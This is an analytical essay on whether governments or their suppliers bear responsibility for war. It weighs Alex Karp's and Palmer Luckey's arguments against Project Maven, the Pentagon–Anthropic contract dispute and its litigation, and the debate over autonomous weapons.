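# Who answers for war, governments or their suppliers? The views of Palantir's and Anduril's leaders

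## What do Karp and Luckey claim about responsibility in war?

Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, an American software company. Palmer Luckey is the founder of Anduril, an American company that makes drones, missiles and the software that connects them. Both companies sell to the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Broadly, both men argue that companies should equip democratic militaries as well as they can, and that elected governments should decide how to use the equipment and answer for that use. The claim about governments is the government-responsibility view.

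Palantir's and Anduril's products help find targets, and both companies keep updating their software after the sale. This makes it harder to separate supplying a tool from taking part in its use. Few people would dispute the same view if a rifle maker held it. Other technology companies have responded to the same worry by refusing military work or by selling only on conditions.

### The two companies and their military business

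Karp founded Palantir in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and others. Its software combines data from incompatible sources so that an analyst can search it all and act on it. DefenseScoop's *Palantir CEO to those who don’t support U.S. military work* reports that Karp, speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos, credited the company's start to a small contract through In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the US intelligence agencies. The customer was struggling to find where terrorists had put improvised explosives.

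In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir earned more from US commercial customers than from the US government for the first time. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reports $984 million in US commercial revenue and $953 million in US government revenue. Total revenue nearly doubled in a year to $2.3 billion, and the company expects about $8.53 billion for all of 2026. Only part of the government revenue comes from the armed forces, since Palantir also works for the Department of Homeland Security and the tax service.

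Luckey founded Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, before starting Anduril in 2017. Anduril's main product is Lattice, a command-and-control program that uses radar, cameras, microphones and other sensors to detect, track and help classify objects, and connects to systems that can stop them. The company also builds jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones. Jeans and Wang (2026), in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, report revenue of $2.2 billion for 2025. Investors valued the company at $61 billion in the spring of 2026, and by July it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $100 billion, compared with Lockheed Martin's $130 billion.

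The contract figures in headlines need more careful reading than the revenue figures because they are maximums. In July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) announced that it had combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over as long as ten years, and said the cap did not commit it to any spending. In March 2026 the Army signed a similar agreement with Anduril, with a ceiling of $20 billion, to run until 2036. Matthew Steckman, Anduril's president, told reporters that "There's no money attached to it" (DroneXL, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026) put the first order, for Lattice to coordinate defences against drones, at $87 million, which is under half of one percent of the ceiling.

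Other deals are tied more closely to actual work. In October 2026 the Navy gave Anduril a contract worth up to $2.9 billion for submarine parts. Gomes and Tiwary (2026), in *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*, explain that the Navy pays according to what the company produces, while Anduril puts $3.7 billion of its own into a Maryland shipyard. In August, Palantir received up to $244 million in Pentagon work without competition, and Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, describes a memo that orders agencies to find uses for the company's software. The two firms also share $192 million in Army orders for TITAN, a ground station that gathers sensor data for targeting. DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026) reports that eight units will be delivered over 18 months.

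Both companies also sell abroad. Anduril supplies US allies. Karp said at Davos that Palantir's software supports the clandestine operations of most Western nations, a claim outsiders have no good way to check. He also said the company had helped Ukraine "philanthropically" with software for locating Russian forces. He defends Palantir's work for Israel's military too.

Luckey now advises the government as well as selling to it. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare and the weapons it will require. Demarest (2026), in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*, notes that Musk's and Luckey's companies both hold big Pentagon contracts. Advising on what to buy is very different from choosing whom to strike, and the government can ignore the advice.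 Still, when a supplier helps advise on what to buy, it is a little too simple to say that the government decides and the supplier only delivers.

### Project Maven

Karp and Luckey both argue from the same episode, which began in 2017 when the Pentagon launched Project Maven. The project used AI to detect, tag and track objects and people in video from American drones, aircraft and satellites. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said it was originally started because people who watch a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things.

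Google, one of the suppliers, decided not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026) report in *Hegseth to meet with Anthropic CEO as safe AI principles collide* that some workers quit over the project and that the Pentagon's reliance on drone surveillance has grown since.

Palantir later became the main software supplier. Its Maven Smart System does much more than label video. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration that Stanley gave in March 2026. The program merges several data feeds into one map, replacing the eight or nine separate systems that commanders used to consult. When a user clicks on an object, it becomes a "detection" and enters a workflow. The program then proposes courses of action, including which aircraft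 or weapon would suit the target. The user picks one, and the program carries the choice forward to the strike. This process used to take hours and can now take minutes or less.

The system has spread quickly. Palantir's contract for it began in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg then ordered the department to make it a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. By that month it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

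None of this means that the software decides on strikes. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the same official distinguishes a program that suggests targets for people to review from one that commanders use to do the targeting itself, and thinks that program-of-record status could in theory move Maven towards the second kind.

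Defenders of the government-responsibility view see the Google episode as a warning because, in their view, a private workforce took away a tool that an elected government had asked for. The protesters saw themselves as declining to help with killing. Google's exit changed who supplied the Pentagon but did not stop the project, so the protesters did not prevent the use they objected to, and the government kept the capability. Google stopped selling but never claimed a right to direct drone operations. A company that leaves is in a different position from one that stays and sets conditions. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic tried to set conditions in early 2026, when it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Someone can believe that governments alone should decide how to use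 weapons and also believe that nobody has to sell them any.

### Three claims and one invented strike

"Governments are responsible for war" can mean at least three things, and an invented case helps distinguish them. A company sells targeting software to the air force of a democracy. The program marks a building as a weapons store and suggests an aircraft and a bomb for the strike. An officer looks at the evidence and approves it. The building turns out to be full of families, and the bomb kills eleven civilians.

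The authority claim is that governments have the right to decide whether and how to use the weapon. In this case the officer had that right, acting under orders and rules that trace back to elected ministers. The company had no say and, on this claim, should have had none. Authority is settled before the bomb falls, and it would have been the same if the building really had held weapons.

The moral claim is that governments bear the blame. But if the company's engineers in the story had known that the program often mistakes crowded houses for storage buildings in that region, and had kept quiet to protect the contract, hardly anyone would say they had done nothing wrong, even though the officer's authority would be the same. We can blame the engineers without excusing the officer, because blame is not a fixed quantity that people must divide. If the officer skipped an obvious check, both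 are at fault. If the officer was as careful as the available information allowed, most of the blame may fall on the engineers, who had no authority over the strike.

The liability claim is that only governments, or the people who act for them, can face punishment or damages in court. Unlike the other two claims, it depends on legal questions such as which court has jurisdiction, what a prosecutor can prove the engineers knew, and whether a military contractor has immunity. Engineers might be clearly to blame even though no court could hold them liable. A company might also have to pay for a defective product even if nobody there acted wrongly. Whether suppliers are in fact exempt depends on statutes and case law, not on a theory of democracy.

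International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies directly to the strike. It consists mainly of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their later protocols and long-standing custom. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian buildings, to take feasible precautions, and to refrain from attacking when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. It binds the states and organised armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and individuals who commit serious violations can be prosecuted for war crimes. The eleven deaths therefore do not by themselves show that anyone broke the law. If the officer had good grounds to think the building was a weapons store and took feasible precautions, the attack may have been lawful, and the moral question about the engineers would still be open.

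### Who has made which claim

Both men make the authority claim. Luckey treats it as a matter of democracy: elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the military uses weapons. Karp agrees, but spends more effort on whether engineers should work for Western governments at all, which is the main theme of *The Technological Republic*, his book with Nicholas Zamiska. In the Davos interview, which is typical, Karp was asked about employees who object to military work. He said that a society needs someone to reduce terrorism and to push back on human rights abuses, which he attributed largely to the West's adversaries, and went on: "You may not agree with that, and bless you. Don't work here." He guessed that two-thirds of Silicon Valley's developers reject Palantir's commitment to such work and that the remaining third want to work nowhere else. These remarks are about whom engineers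 should work for, and do not address who is to blame when that work goes wrong.

An outright statement of the moral claim is easier to find from an ally of the position. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote a column for The Washington Times (2026) in February, at the height of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Leamer writes that elected politicians and the civilians they appoint to run defence "bear the moral and political responsibility for the use of force." Leamer adds that voters can hold these people to account, but not a private contractor. The column does not mention Karp or Luckey, so the statement should be attributed only to Leamer.

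Leamer supports it with examples. Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant during the Second World War and never asked to review the target lists. Oshkosh makes armoured vehicles for the US military and does not publicly question where they go. Nobody expects a mechanic to approve a fighter's flight path, or a baker who supplies the mess hall to approve the rules of engagement. These examples support the authority claim well, since it would be odd for any of these suppliers to hold a veto. They support the moral claim less well, because a program that proposes a target and a weapon is more directly involved in the killing than a baker, or than Ford's workers, who did not suggest which buildings to bomb. In the invented strike, the engineers were at fault because they did not tell the buyer what they knew about their own product. A mechanic who knowingly sent up a faulty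 jet would be to blame in the same way.

Leamer's wording is also looser than it first appears, because leaders can bear moral responsibility without bearing all of it. The reason given, that leaders answer to voters, supports letting them decide, but only as far as voters can find out what they decided. When DefenseScoop asked about the military's use of Maven in the spring of 2026, Palantir referred the questions to the Pentagon, in line with the government-responsibility view. The Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

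None of the three appears to argue that only governments can be legally liable. Leamer writes about moral and political responsibility and does not discuss courts. Karp and Luckey believe that governments should decide, but this does not commit them to the claim about liability. Either man could consistently accept that the families of the eleven dead should be able to sue the company that hid the defect.

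## Why does Karp say software companies should serve the US and Israeli militaries?

Karp gave his fullest answer in *The Technological Republic* (2025), which he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. They complain that America's best engineers make photo-sharing apps when they ought to be helping to defend the country. In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points and posted them on X, where they drew 32 million views, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that critics saw "techno-fascism" in the post. The point that drew most scrutiny, that some cultures are "regressive and harmful", has little to do with who answers for war.

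Karp's relevant arguments concern a debt to the state, deterrence, rivals who will build AI weapons anyway, and a duty to soldiers. Nearly all of this is about the United States, and some of it does not apply to Israel.

### What engineers owe the state

Karp and Zamiska argue from history that the engineering elite has an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Palantir's 22-point summary, calls this a "moral debt". Fairchild Camera and Instrument, for example, whose semiconductor division made the first primitive personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA spy satellites from the late 1950s. For a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. The Air Force also supported the research behind "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a classic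 1960 paper by the psychologist Joseph Licklider on how people and computers might think together.

Even if the debt is real, technology companies might repay it without doing military work. They already pay taxes, and Karp and Zamiska themselves include medicine and education in the work that Silicon Valley has neglected. Most of today's programmers also had nothing to do with the Cold War contracts. The book has another argument that fits them better, which is that engineers who avoid military work enjoy the protection of the American "security umbrella" but bear none of its costs. This is a charge of free-riding, so it doesn't depend on who benefited from past contracts. It is exaggerated, since engineers help pay for the armed forces through their taxes, but few of them take any of the physical risk.

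The picture of an industry that shuns the military was already out of date when the book came out. Ma (2025), in *Top Palantir execs slam Silicon Valley*, notes that Google had recently loosened its own limits on military use of its AI. Voloj Dessauer (2025), in *America’s Discontent with Democracy*, adds that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all announced work with the US military. According to a critical review in The American Conservative, the new Manhattan Project that the book proposes is also arguably under way, in the $500 billion Stargate programme of AI data centres. Karp could reply that a company can sign a military contract without its staff supporting the work. Voloj Dessauer, a law professor who likes the book, thinks that ordinary tech workers may still be hesitant, and 13 former Palantir employees published a letter in 2025 criticising the company's work with the Trump administration.

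### Deterrence and the rivals

Deterrence works when an enemy expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. Karp and Zamiska think the atomic age of deterrence is ending and the next will be based on AI. They want the Pentagon to become good at designing, building and buying AI weapons, by which they mean drone swarms and robots. According to Voloj Dessauer, the plan is for the United States and its allies to keep exclusive control of the most advanced of these weapons.

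Karp had already compared AI with nuclear arms in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a 2023 essay for The New York Times, where he also wrote that the emergent abilities of the latest language models "are not well understood". The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares objected in *AI’s Oppenheimer moment?* that he avoided any deep reflection on accountability. The objection seems fair, because if even the makers of a system cannot fully predict what it will do, the officer who uses it is even less able to, and saying that "the government decides" does not settle who should answer when the system does something unexpected.

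The nuclear comparison has another weakness. Nuclear weapons have deterred since 1945 without anyone firing them in war, while armies use targeting software whenever they fight. Dardari (2026) writes in *Alex Karp Is Not Your Friend*, a piece for the campaign group Revolving Door Project, that US forces used the Maven Smart System on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. An enemy can also roughly count warheads, but it will struggle to judge the quality of an opponent's software without fighting it. Better software may well help the United States win wars, but it is much less clear that it prevents them. The long peace among great powers, which Palantir credits to American strength, is weak evidence because nuclear weapons existed throughout it.

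Karp also argues that adversaries will not stop to debate the merits of AI weapons, so the only open questions are, in Palantir's words, "who will build them and for what purpose". If this is right, an American engineer who refuses to build them only affects who has the best ones, not whether they exist. This argument does not fit easily with the hope of exclusive control, since rivals who are certain to build the weapons will have them too. Karp presumably means that the US should have a lead rather than a monopoly.

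A lead over China is a reason to build the weapons, but not to use them in any particular place, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether a given strike is right. Karp and Zamiska say that purpose matters, but they expect the engineer to consider it once, when choosing which country to arm, rather than for each war.

### The Marine's rifle

In point seven of the summary, Palantir argues that when a Marine wants a better rifle, Americans ought to make one, and that they should treat a request for better software in the same way. It says the country should be able to keep debating whether military action abroad is appropriate while staying "unflinching" in its commitment to the people it has sent into danger. The book has a whole chapter on this, "Building a Better Rifle".

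This argument rests on loyalty more than on democracy. Soldiers do not choose their wars, and it would be wrong to make them suffer for a bad policy by sending them out with poor equipment. For example, a review at Econlib retells the book's account of how the US military used Palantir's software in Afghanistan in 2012 to predict where insurgents had planted bombs. Someone who thought the war was a mistake could still have been glad to help with that.

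The same episode shows a limit to Karp's deference to government, which covers how the state uses its weapons but not which ones it buys. According to Voloj Dessauer, Army Special Forces preferred Palantir's software, but senior Pentagon officials repeatedly rejected it in favour of a worse system from a large contractor. The military began to consider commercial alternatives only after Palantir and SpaceX sued. Suing is a legitimate way to disagree with a government, but Palantir was siding with the soldiers who wanted its software against the officials who decided what to buy.

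The rifle rule also covers much more software than loyalty to soldiers can justify. Software that finds roadside bombs protects the soldiers who patrol the road, but a program that picks out a target hundreds of miles away may not protect any soldier. The case for building it then has to rest on the merits of the strike, which engineers are supposed to leave to others under the rule.

From the other direction, the Libertarian Institute's *A Palantir Manifesto* complains that the rifle line excuses the Pentagon's every whim and decades of waste. This is a little unfair, because Karp's book attacks military purchasing at length. In one of its stories, American jets flew in the first Gulf War without two-way radios because the rules kept the military from buying a $20 device.

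In a friendly review of the book, Voloj Dessauer asks when, if ever, refusing to cooperate with the government is patriotic. The book does not answer this question. At Davos, Karp said that people who object should work somewhere else, and he blessed them for it. His position leaves room for conscience, but it makes the "affirmative obligation" seem rather optional.

The essayist Alex Priou observes that Karp and Zamiska say very little about what makes their technological republic a republic, and much more about its technologists. This is a serious omission for the view that governments are responsible for war, because that view depends on voters being able to control what their government does with the weapons. Karp can reply that the United States already has a constitution and that a software executive doesn't need to write another. Yet he and Zamiska doubt that the existing arrangement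 works. They suggest that the country should consider moving away from an all-volunteer army and fight its next war only if everyone shares the risk and the cost. Without a draft, they write, political elites have "enlisted others to fight their wars abroad". If so, the people who decide on war are unlikely to feel its consequences, which is a reason to be less confident about leaving everything to them. The rifle rule, however, does not depend on there being a draft.

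### Israel

The book does not mention Israel. Voloj Dessauer finds this somewhat surprising, because Karp was one of the most outspoken chief executives after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Palantir took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying it "stands with Israel". In January 2024 it agreed to a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry to supply technology for the war.

Much of the book's argument does not apply to work for the Israeli military, because Silicon Valley does not owe its rise to the Israeli state and American voters did not send Israeli soldiers into danger. The case for alliances does apply, since Karp and Zamiska want to preserve the advantage that the United States and its allies "in Europe and elsewhere" hold over their adversaries. Voloj Dessauer adds that Israel already has much of what they want for America, including compulsory service and close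 ties between the army and the technology industry. These are reasons to admire Israel or want it as an ally, but they do not show that a particular campaign deserves support.

The appeal to elections is also weaker in Israel's case. Israeli voters can remove a government that misuses Palantir's software, but Palestinians in Gaza cannot, though the same is true of foreigners in almost any war, including American ones. Sales to Israel pose a special difficulty because Americans cannot vote out the Israeli government either. They can only press Washington to restrict exports or aid.

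Karp defends the results of Palantir's military work himself rather than leaving governments to justify them. When a protester at a forum in Washington in the spring of 2025 shouted that Palantir's technology kills Palestinians, he replied, "Mostly terrorists, that's true." He accepted that the technology contributes to the deaths and defended them by describing who the dead were, when he could have said that targeting was a matter for Israel's government. Because he made a claim about who was killed, it is fair to ask how he knows. By saying "mostly", he also conceded that some of the dead were not terrorists, but he did not say in his reply who answers for them.

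### The boat strikes and Iran

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration accused of carrying drugs. Many lawyers doubted that the military had any right to kill the crews. *Alex Karp's post-election damage control* (Bellack, 2026), a hostile commentary, cites a Fox headline from that November describing Karp as backing the bombing.

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December, an interviewer pressed Karp on whether the strikes were constitutional. Karp said he liked the question because "the more constitutional you want to make it", the more precise the military would have to be and the more it would need his product. Tangermann (2026), in *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords*, refers to Karp "musing about legalizing war crimes". That is too harsh, since Karp was claiming that legal limits are good for Palantir's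 business because its software helps armies comply with them.

This is true of some legal limits. If the law allows an attack only on certain people, better data can help establish who is on the boat. But the main dispute was whether the president may order the military to kill suspected smugglers at all. Precision doesn't settle that, because killing someone the state has no right to kill is unlawful however accurate the strike is.

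Karp's public support for the strikes is consistent with the view that governments, not their suppliers, are responsible for decisions about war. Under that view, he can argue for a policy like any other citizen, as long as suppliers don't make the decision themselves. His support does make his position easier to hold, because he is deferring to a decision he agrees with.

The war with Iran shows how the rifle rule applies to a company when the dispute is about a whole war. Dardari calls the war illegal. Palantir published its 22 points about seven weeks after the war began, and by their logic Congress, the courts and the voters should settle such a charge while the company keeps supplying its software. This division of labour is coherent, but if the critics are right, the company goes on equipping an illegal war until those institutions act, and a later ruling cannot reverse the deaths in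 the meantime.

### The customers Palantir refuses

Karp does not serve every government that asks. Before Palantir listed its shares in 2020, it told investors it would not sell to the Chinese Communist Party. This is consistent with his view, which concerns elected governments and their allies.

Other refusals are harder to reconcile with his argument. In January 2017, shortly before Donald Trump first took office, Karp told Forbes that Palantir would refuse if the government asked it to help build a registry of Muslims. He also reportedly says he stopped working with a government customer whose conduct he considered unacceptable.

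Refusing to sell does not contradict the authority claim. But when Karp ruled out the registry, he judged one use of his software for himself and found it unacceptable, so the rifle rule no longer covers everything an elected government may request. He needs a principle that distinguishes the registry from the boat strikes.

Legality does not explain the difference between a registry and the boat strikes, because people disputed whether the strikes were legal. Perhaps the difference is that the state would use a registry against people at home, where Karp and Zamiska place great weight on individual rights, while the strikes used force abroad. That distinction is respectable, and many constitutions make a similar one. It would still have to account for Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in 2025 ICE gave the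 company a $30 million contract, without competition, for ImmigrationOS, a platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations.

### Do AI labs answer for themselves?

In September 2026 Karp told CNBC that AI developers answer for their own actions. Accounts of the interview differ on whether he was also urging the government to nationalise the AI labs or only describing what he thinks the labs want, so we can't safely say he proposed it. He is not neutral about these companies. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (Farrell, 2026) covers an interview in which he railed against the AI industry.

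Karp seems to apply a double standard by holding AI labs responsible for what they do while letting military suppliers pass responsibility to the state. He could reasonably reply that in both cases he holds people responsible for the decisions they make. A lab chooses what to train, how to test it and when to release it to the public, usually without government instruction. If the release does harm, no elected official made the decision. When an air force uses Maven, its officers choose the targets under orders that trace back to elected leaders.

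This makes his positions consistent, but it also means that his remark applies to Palantir. The company, rather than any minister, decides how thoroughly to test its software and how candid its engineers are with commanders about the errors they find. The engineers in the hypothetical strike on the apartment building made the same kinds of decisions. Palantir should answer for its decisions just as a lab should. The two kinds of company are also less different than they were. Labs sell to the Pentagon, as the dispute over Anthropic's conditions showed, and Palantir now earns more from American businesses than from the US government.

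### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Eight days later Politico published an interview in which Karp said he had been a Democrat all his life and called Palantir's products "essentially progressive". Asked about particular politicians, he said, "we are not a political organization". Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, took part in the conversation, and *Palantir rebrands as “progressive”* (Ecarma, 2026) notes that Palantir had hired him.

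Critics scorned Karp's claim that Palantir is progressive. Zhang (2026), in *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto*, recalls that Karp gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump group, in 2024. Tangermann thinks Karp wants to avoid scrutiny from the new Congress, which seems likely enough.

This criticism has some force against Karp's sincerity, but less against the view that governments, not their suppliers, answer for war. A supplier that defers to elected governments ought to serve even the ones it dislikes, and its executives may vote and donate as they please. Palantir has worked for ICE since 2011, under presidents of both parties. Even if Karp is now trying to please the election winners, he could still accept that voters choose who directs the military.

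Pequeño (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Says He Is Open To Backing Democrats*, reports that Karp would consider supporting a Democrat in 2028, but not a member of the Democratic Socialists of America. He was talking about his own support, not Palantir's contracts. There has never been a president from that group, so it is unknown whether Palantir would serve one as readily as any other and accept an order to end its work for Israel.

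Immigration provides the best evidence so far that Karp defers to the government even when he disagrees with it. He acknowledged to Politico that the administration had mishandled enforcement, and he welcomed Trump's admission that the crackdown may have been "too tough", saying he had been making the same point in private. If that is accurate, he disagreed with the policy while Palantir kept supplying the software, as his view requires. But the evidence for his private criticism is his own word, given after voters had already punished the policy.

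## Why does Luckey say elected leaders, not companies, should decide how weapons are used?

Luckey gives suppliers less room to refuse the government than Karp does. Karp once ruled out helping the government build a registry of Muslims, while Luckey told the New York Post in March 2026 that he would follow the government "in all cases" on whom Anduril may sell to. He made that remark, and his clearest statements about who should control weapons, in response to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

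### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon when talks over its contract broke down in February 2026. Anthropic wanted to rule out Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) points to a January Pentagon memo that apparently removed a requirement that operators of such weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company could not "in good conscience" do as the Pentagon asked.

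Between 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label restricts military contractors' dealings with a company, and the government had usually kept it for foreign firms such as Huawei. They also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Within hours of the first measures, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon, which OpenAI says contains the same safeguards.

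Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin says of the evidence offered to justify the government's measures, "The record is slim." ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she found officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its models.

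On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the other law, by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as not covering a contractor that is open about the restrictions it enforces.

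For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own procurement under the law the appeals court considered, but Lin's ruling against the parallel designation also stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

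Luckey supported the designation, and in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, he says he would have gone further. But a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying without such a designation. The judges had to decide whether it could also penalise the supplier. Luckey's argument about democracy is a good reason to let the Pentagon end a contract, but a much weaker one for trying to cut a company off from every other defence contractor.

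### Luckey's argument

Luckey bases his argument on civilian control of the armed forces, in which voters choose leaders who direct the military within the law. In his view, if a supplier adds its own limits, its unelected executives take over part of that control. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes him telling the New York Post that these decisions must stay "in the hands of the people", and that anyone who wants defence companies to apply stricter rules than the law does in choosing their customers wants a "corporatocracy". He holds this view regardless of who is president.

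On X, Luckey gave the example of a contract that forbids the military to target innocent civilians. Hardly anyone would object to such a clause, but somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian, and when a death is the result of targeting rather than collateral damage. Luckey says that law and policy already answer these questions, and that the clause would let a company substitute its own answers.

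Luckey has found a real difficulty. Suppose a farmer drives ammunition to a militia twice a week. Military lawyers can disagree about when, if ever, an army may attack him, and a software company that can switch off its product can impose its own view without winning in court. But the problem is who interprets the clause, and the contract could leave that to the Pentagon's lawyers or to a judge. It could also bar the company from cutting off service while a dispute is being settled. Executives would then have very little power over operations.

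Luckey's second argument is practical. He told Axios that if every supplier had its own rules, the Pentagon would face a "patchwork" and would have to check each operation against five companies' versions of what is allowed. This seems right, especially for a strike that uses several firms' software at once. But the argument applies more to badly drafted or conflicting terms than to a single rule that all suppliers share, and if OpenAI is right about its own contract, the Pentagon has already accepted much the same limits from one supplier.

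In the same interview, Luckey weakened his case by saying he thought a more tactful negotiator could probably have won "something equivalent to those policies" from the Pentagon. If so, the Pentagon could have accepted the limits, and the dispute was partly about tact. Luckey might answer that the Pentagon stays in charge when it adopts a limit as its own policy, but not when a supplier sets the same limit in its terms of use. That distinction is fair, but it makes the dispute much smaller than a choice between democracy and corporate rule.

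### The case for autonomous weapons

Luckey also disagrees with Anthropic about autonomous weapons themselves. Anduril makes the FQ-44 Fury, which he calls the Air Force's first autonomous fighter jet. In a Fox News interview quoted in *Palmer Luckey makes ethical argument for using AI in War* (2025), he argued that decisions about life and death are "too morally fraught" to make without the best technology available, because people who kill in war should be as certain as they can and keep collateral damage low. He put it more bluntly in a line featured in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey*, saying there is no moral high ground in using inferior technology.

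The best part of Luckey's argument is his comparison with land mines. A mine kills without anyone deciding on the particular victim. It cannot tell a tank from a school bus, and a weapon that can is clearly better. Armies have used mines for generations, so people who say that no machine should ever kill without a human decision are objecting to something much older than AI.

Mines are a low standard for comparison, however. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because the mines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. An autonomous drone may also replace a pilot or soldier who would have looked before firing, and in that case it should be compared with that person.

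Luckey thinks machines can do well on this test too. In a May interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he said engineers can build AI for weapons that responds "the exact same way every single time", unlike a chatbot. For example, he said a Chinese destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake make it impossible to mistake for a fishing boat, and that he would bet his life on every such detection.

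Luckey's example makes a convincing case for using autonomous weapons against large ships such as destroyers, but a far weaker one for using them in a town. Software can give the same wrong answer every time, and a warship is about the easiest military target to recognise. On land, the difference between a fighter and a civilian often depends on what a person is doing and why, which a heat signature doesn't show.

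Luckey's contrast between weapons AI and chatbots also supports Anthropic's position. Claude is a large language model, the kind of AI that Luckey says is "radically different" from what flies a fighter jet, and he did not dispute that such models hallucinate. By his account, a company that refuses to let its language model run a weapon may be making a sound engineering judgment. The government's lawyers made a similar point in Lin's court when they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. They meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it applies equally to a model from a supplier who sets no conditions.

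Luckey told Axios that the Pentagon had made sure the chain of command, not a company, is responsible for the use of force. He has also said that Anduril's weapons have a kill switch that lets a human operator step in. The switch is useful only if someone is watching and the radio link works, but armies most want autonomy where the enemy is jamming that link. The officer who launches a weapon can still answer for launching it, but whether that officer can answer for a misidentified target depends on how much the maker said about when the software fails.

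Luckey's example of the civilian clause raises a further problem. A weapon that chooses its own targets needs a rule for what it may attack, and engineers at a company write much of that rule. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) opens a series on how manufacturers and software firms build the law of armed conflict into autonomous systems. If it is dangerous for a company to interpret "civilian" in a contract, Luckey should worry at least as much when a company interprets it in code. He can reply that the military tests the code and decides whether to accept it. That is a good reply if the testing is thorough, but thorough testing would require testers who understand the software almost as well as the people who wrote it.

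### Objections to the democratic argument

A company can refuse to sell to the government without controlling what the government does. The Pentagon turned down Anthropic's offer of a product with limits, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were willing to supply theirs. Luckey told the New York Post that if tech companies could behave as Google did over Project Maven, their executives would have "more foreign policy power than the president". But the president was able to continue Project Maven without Google.

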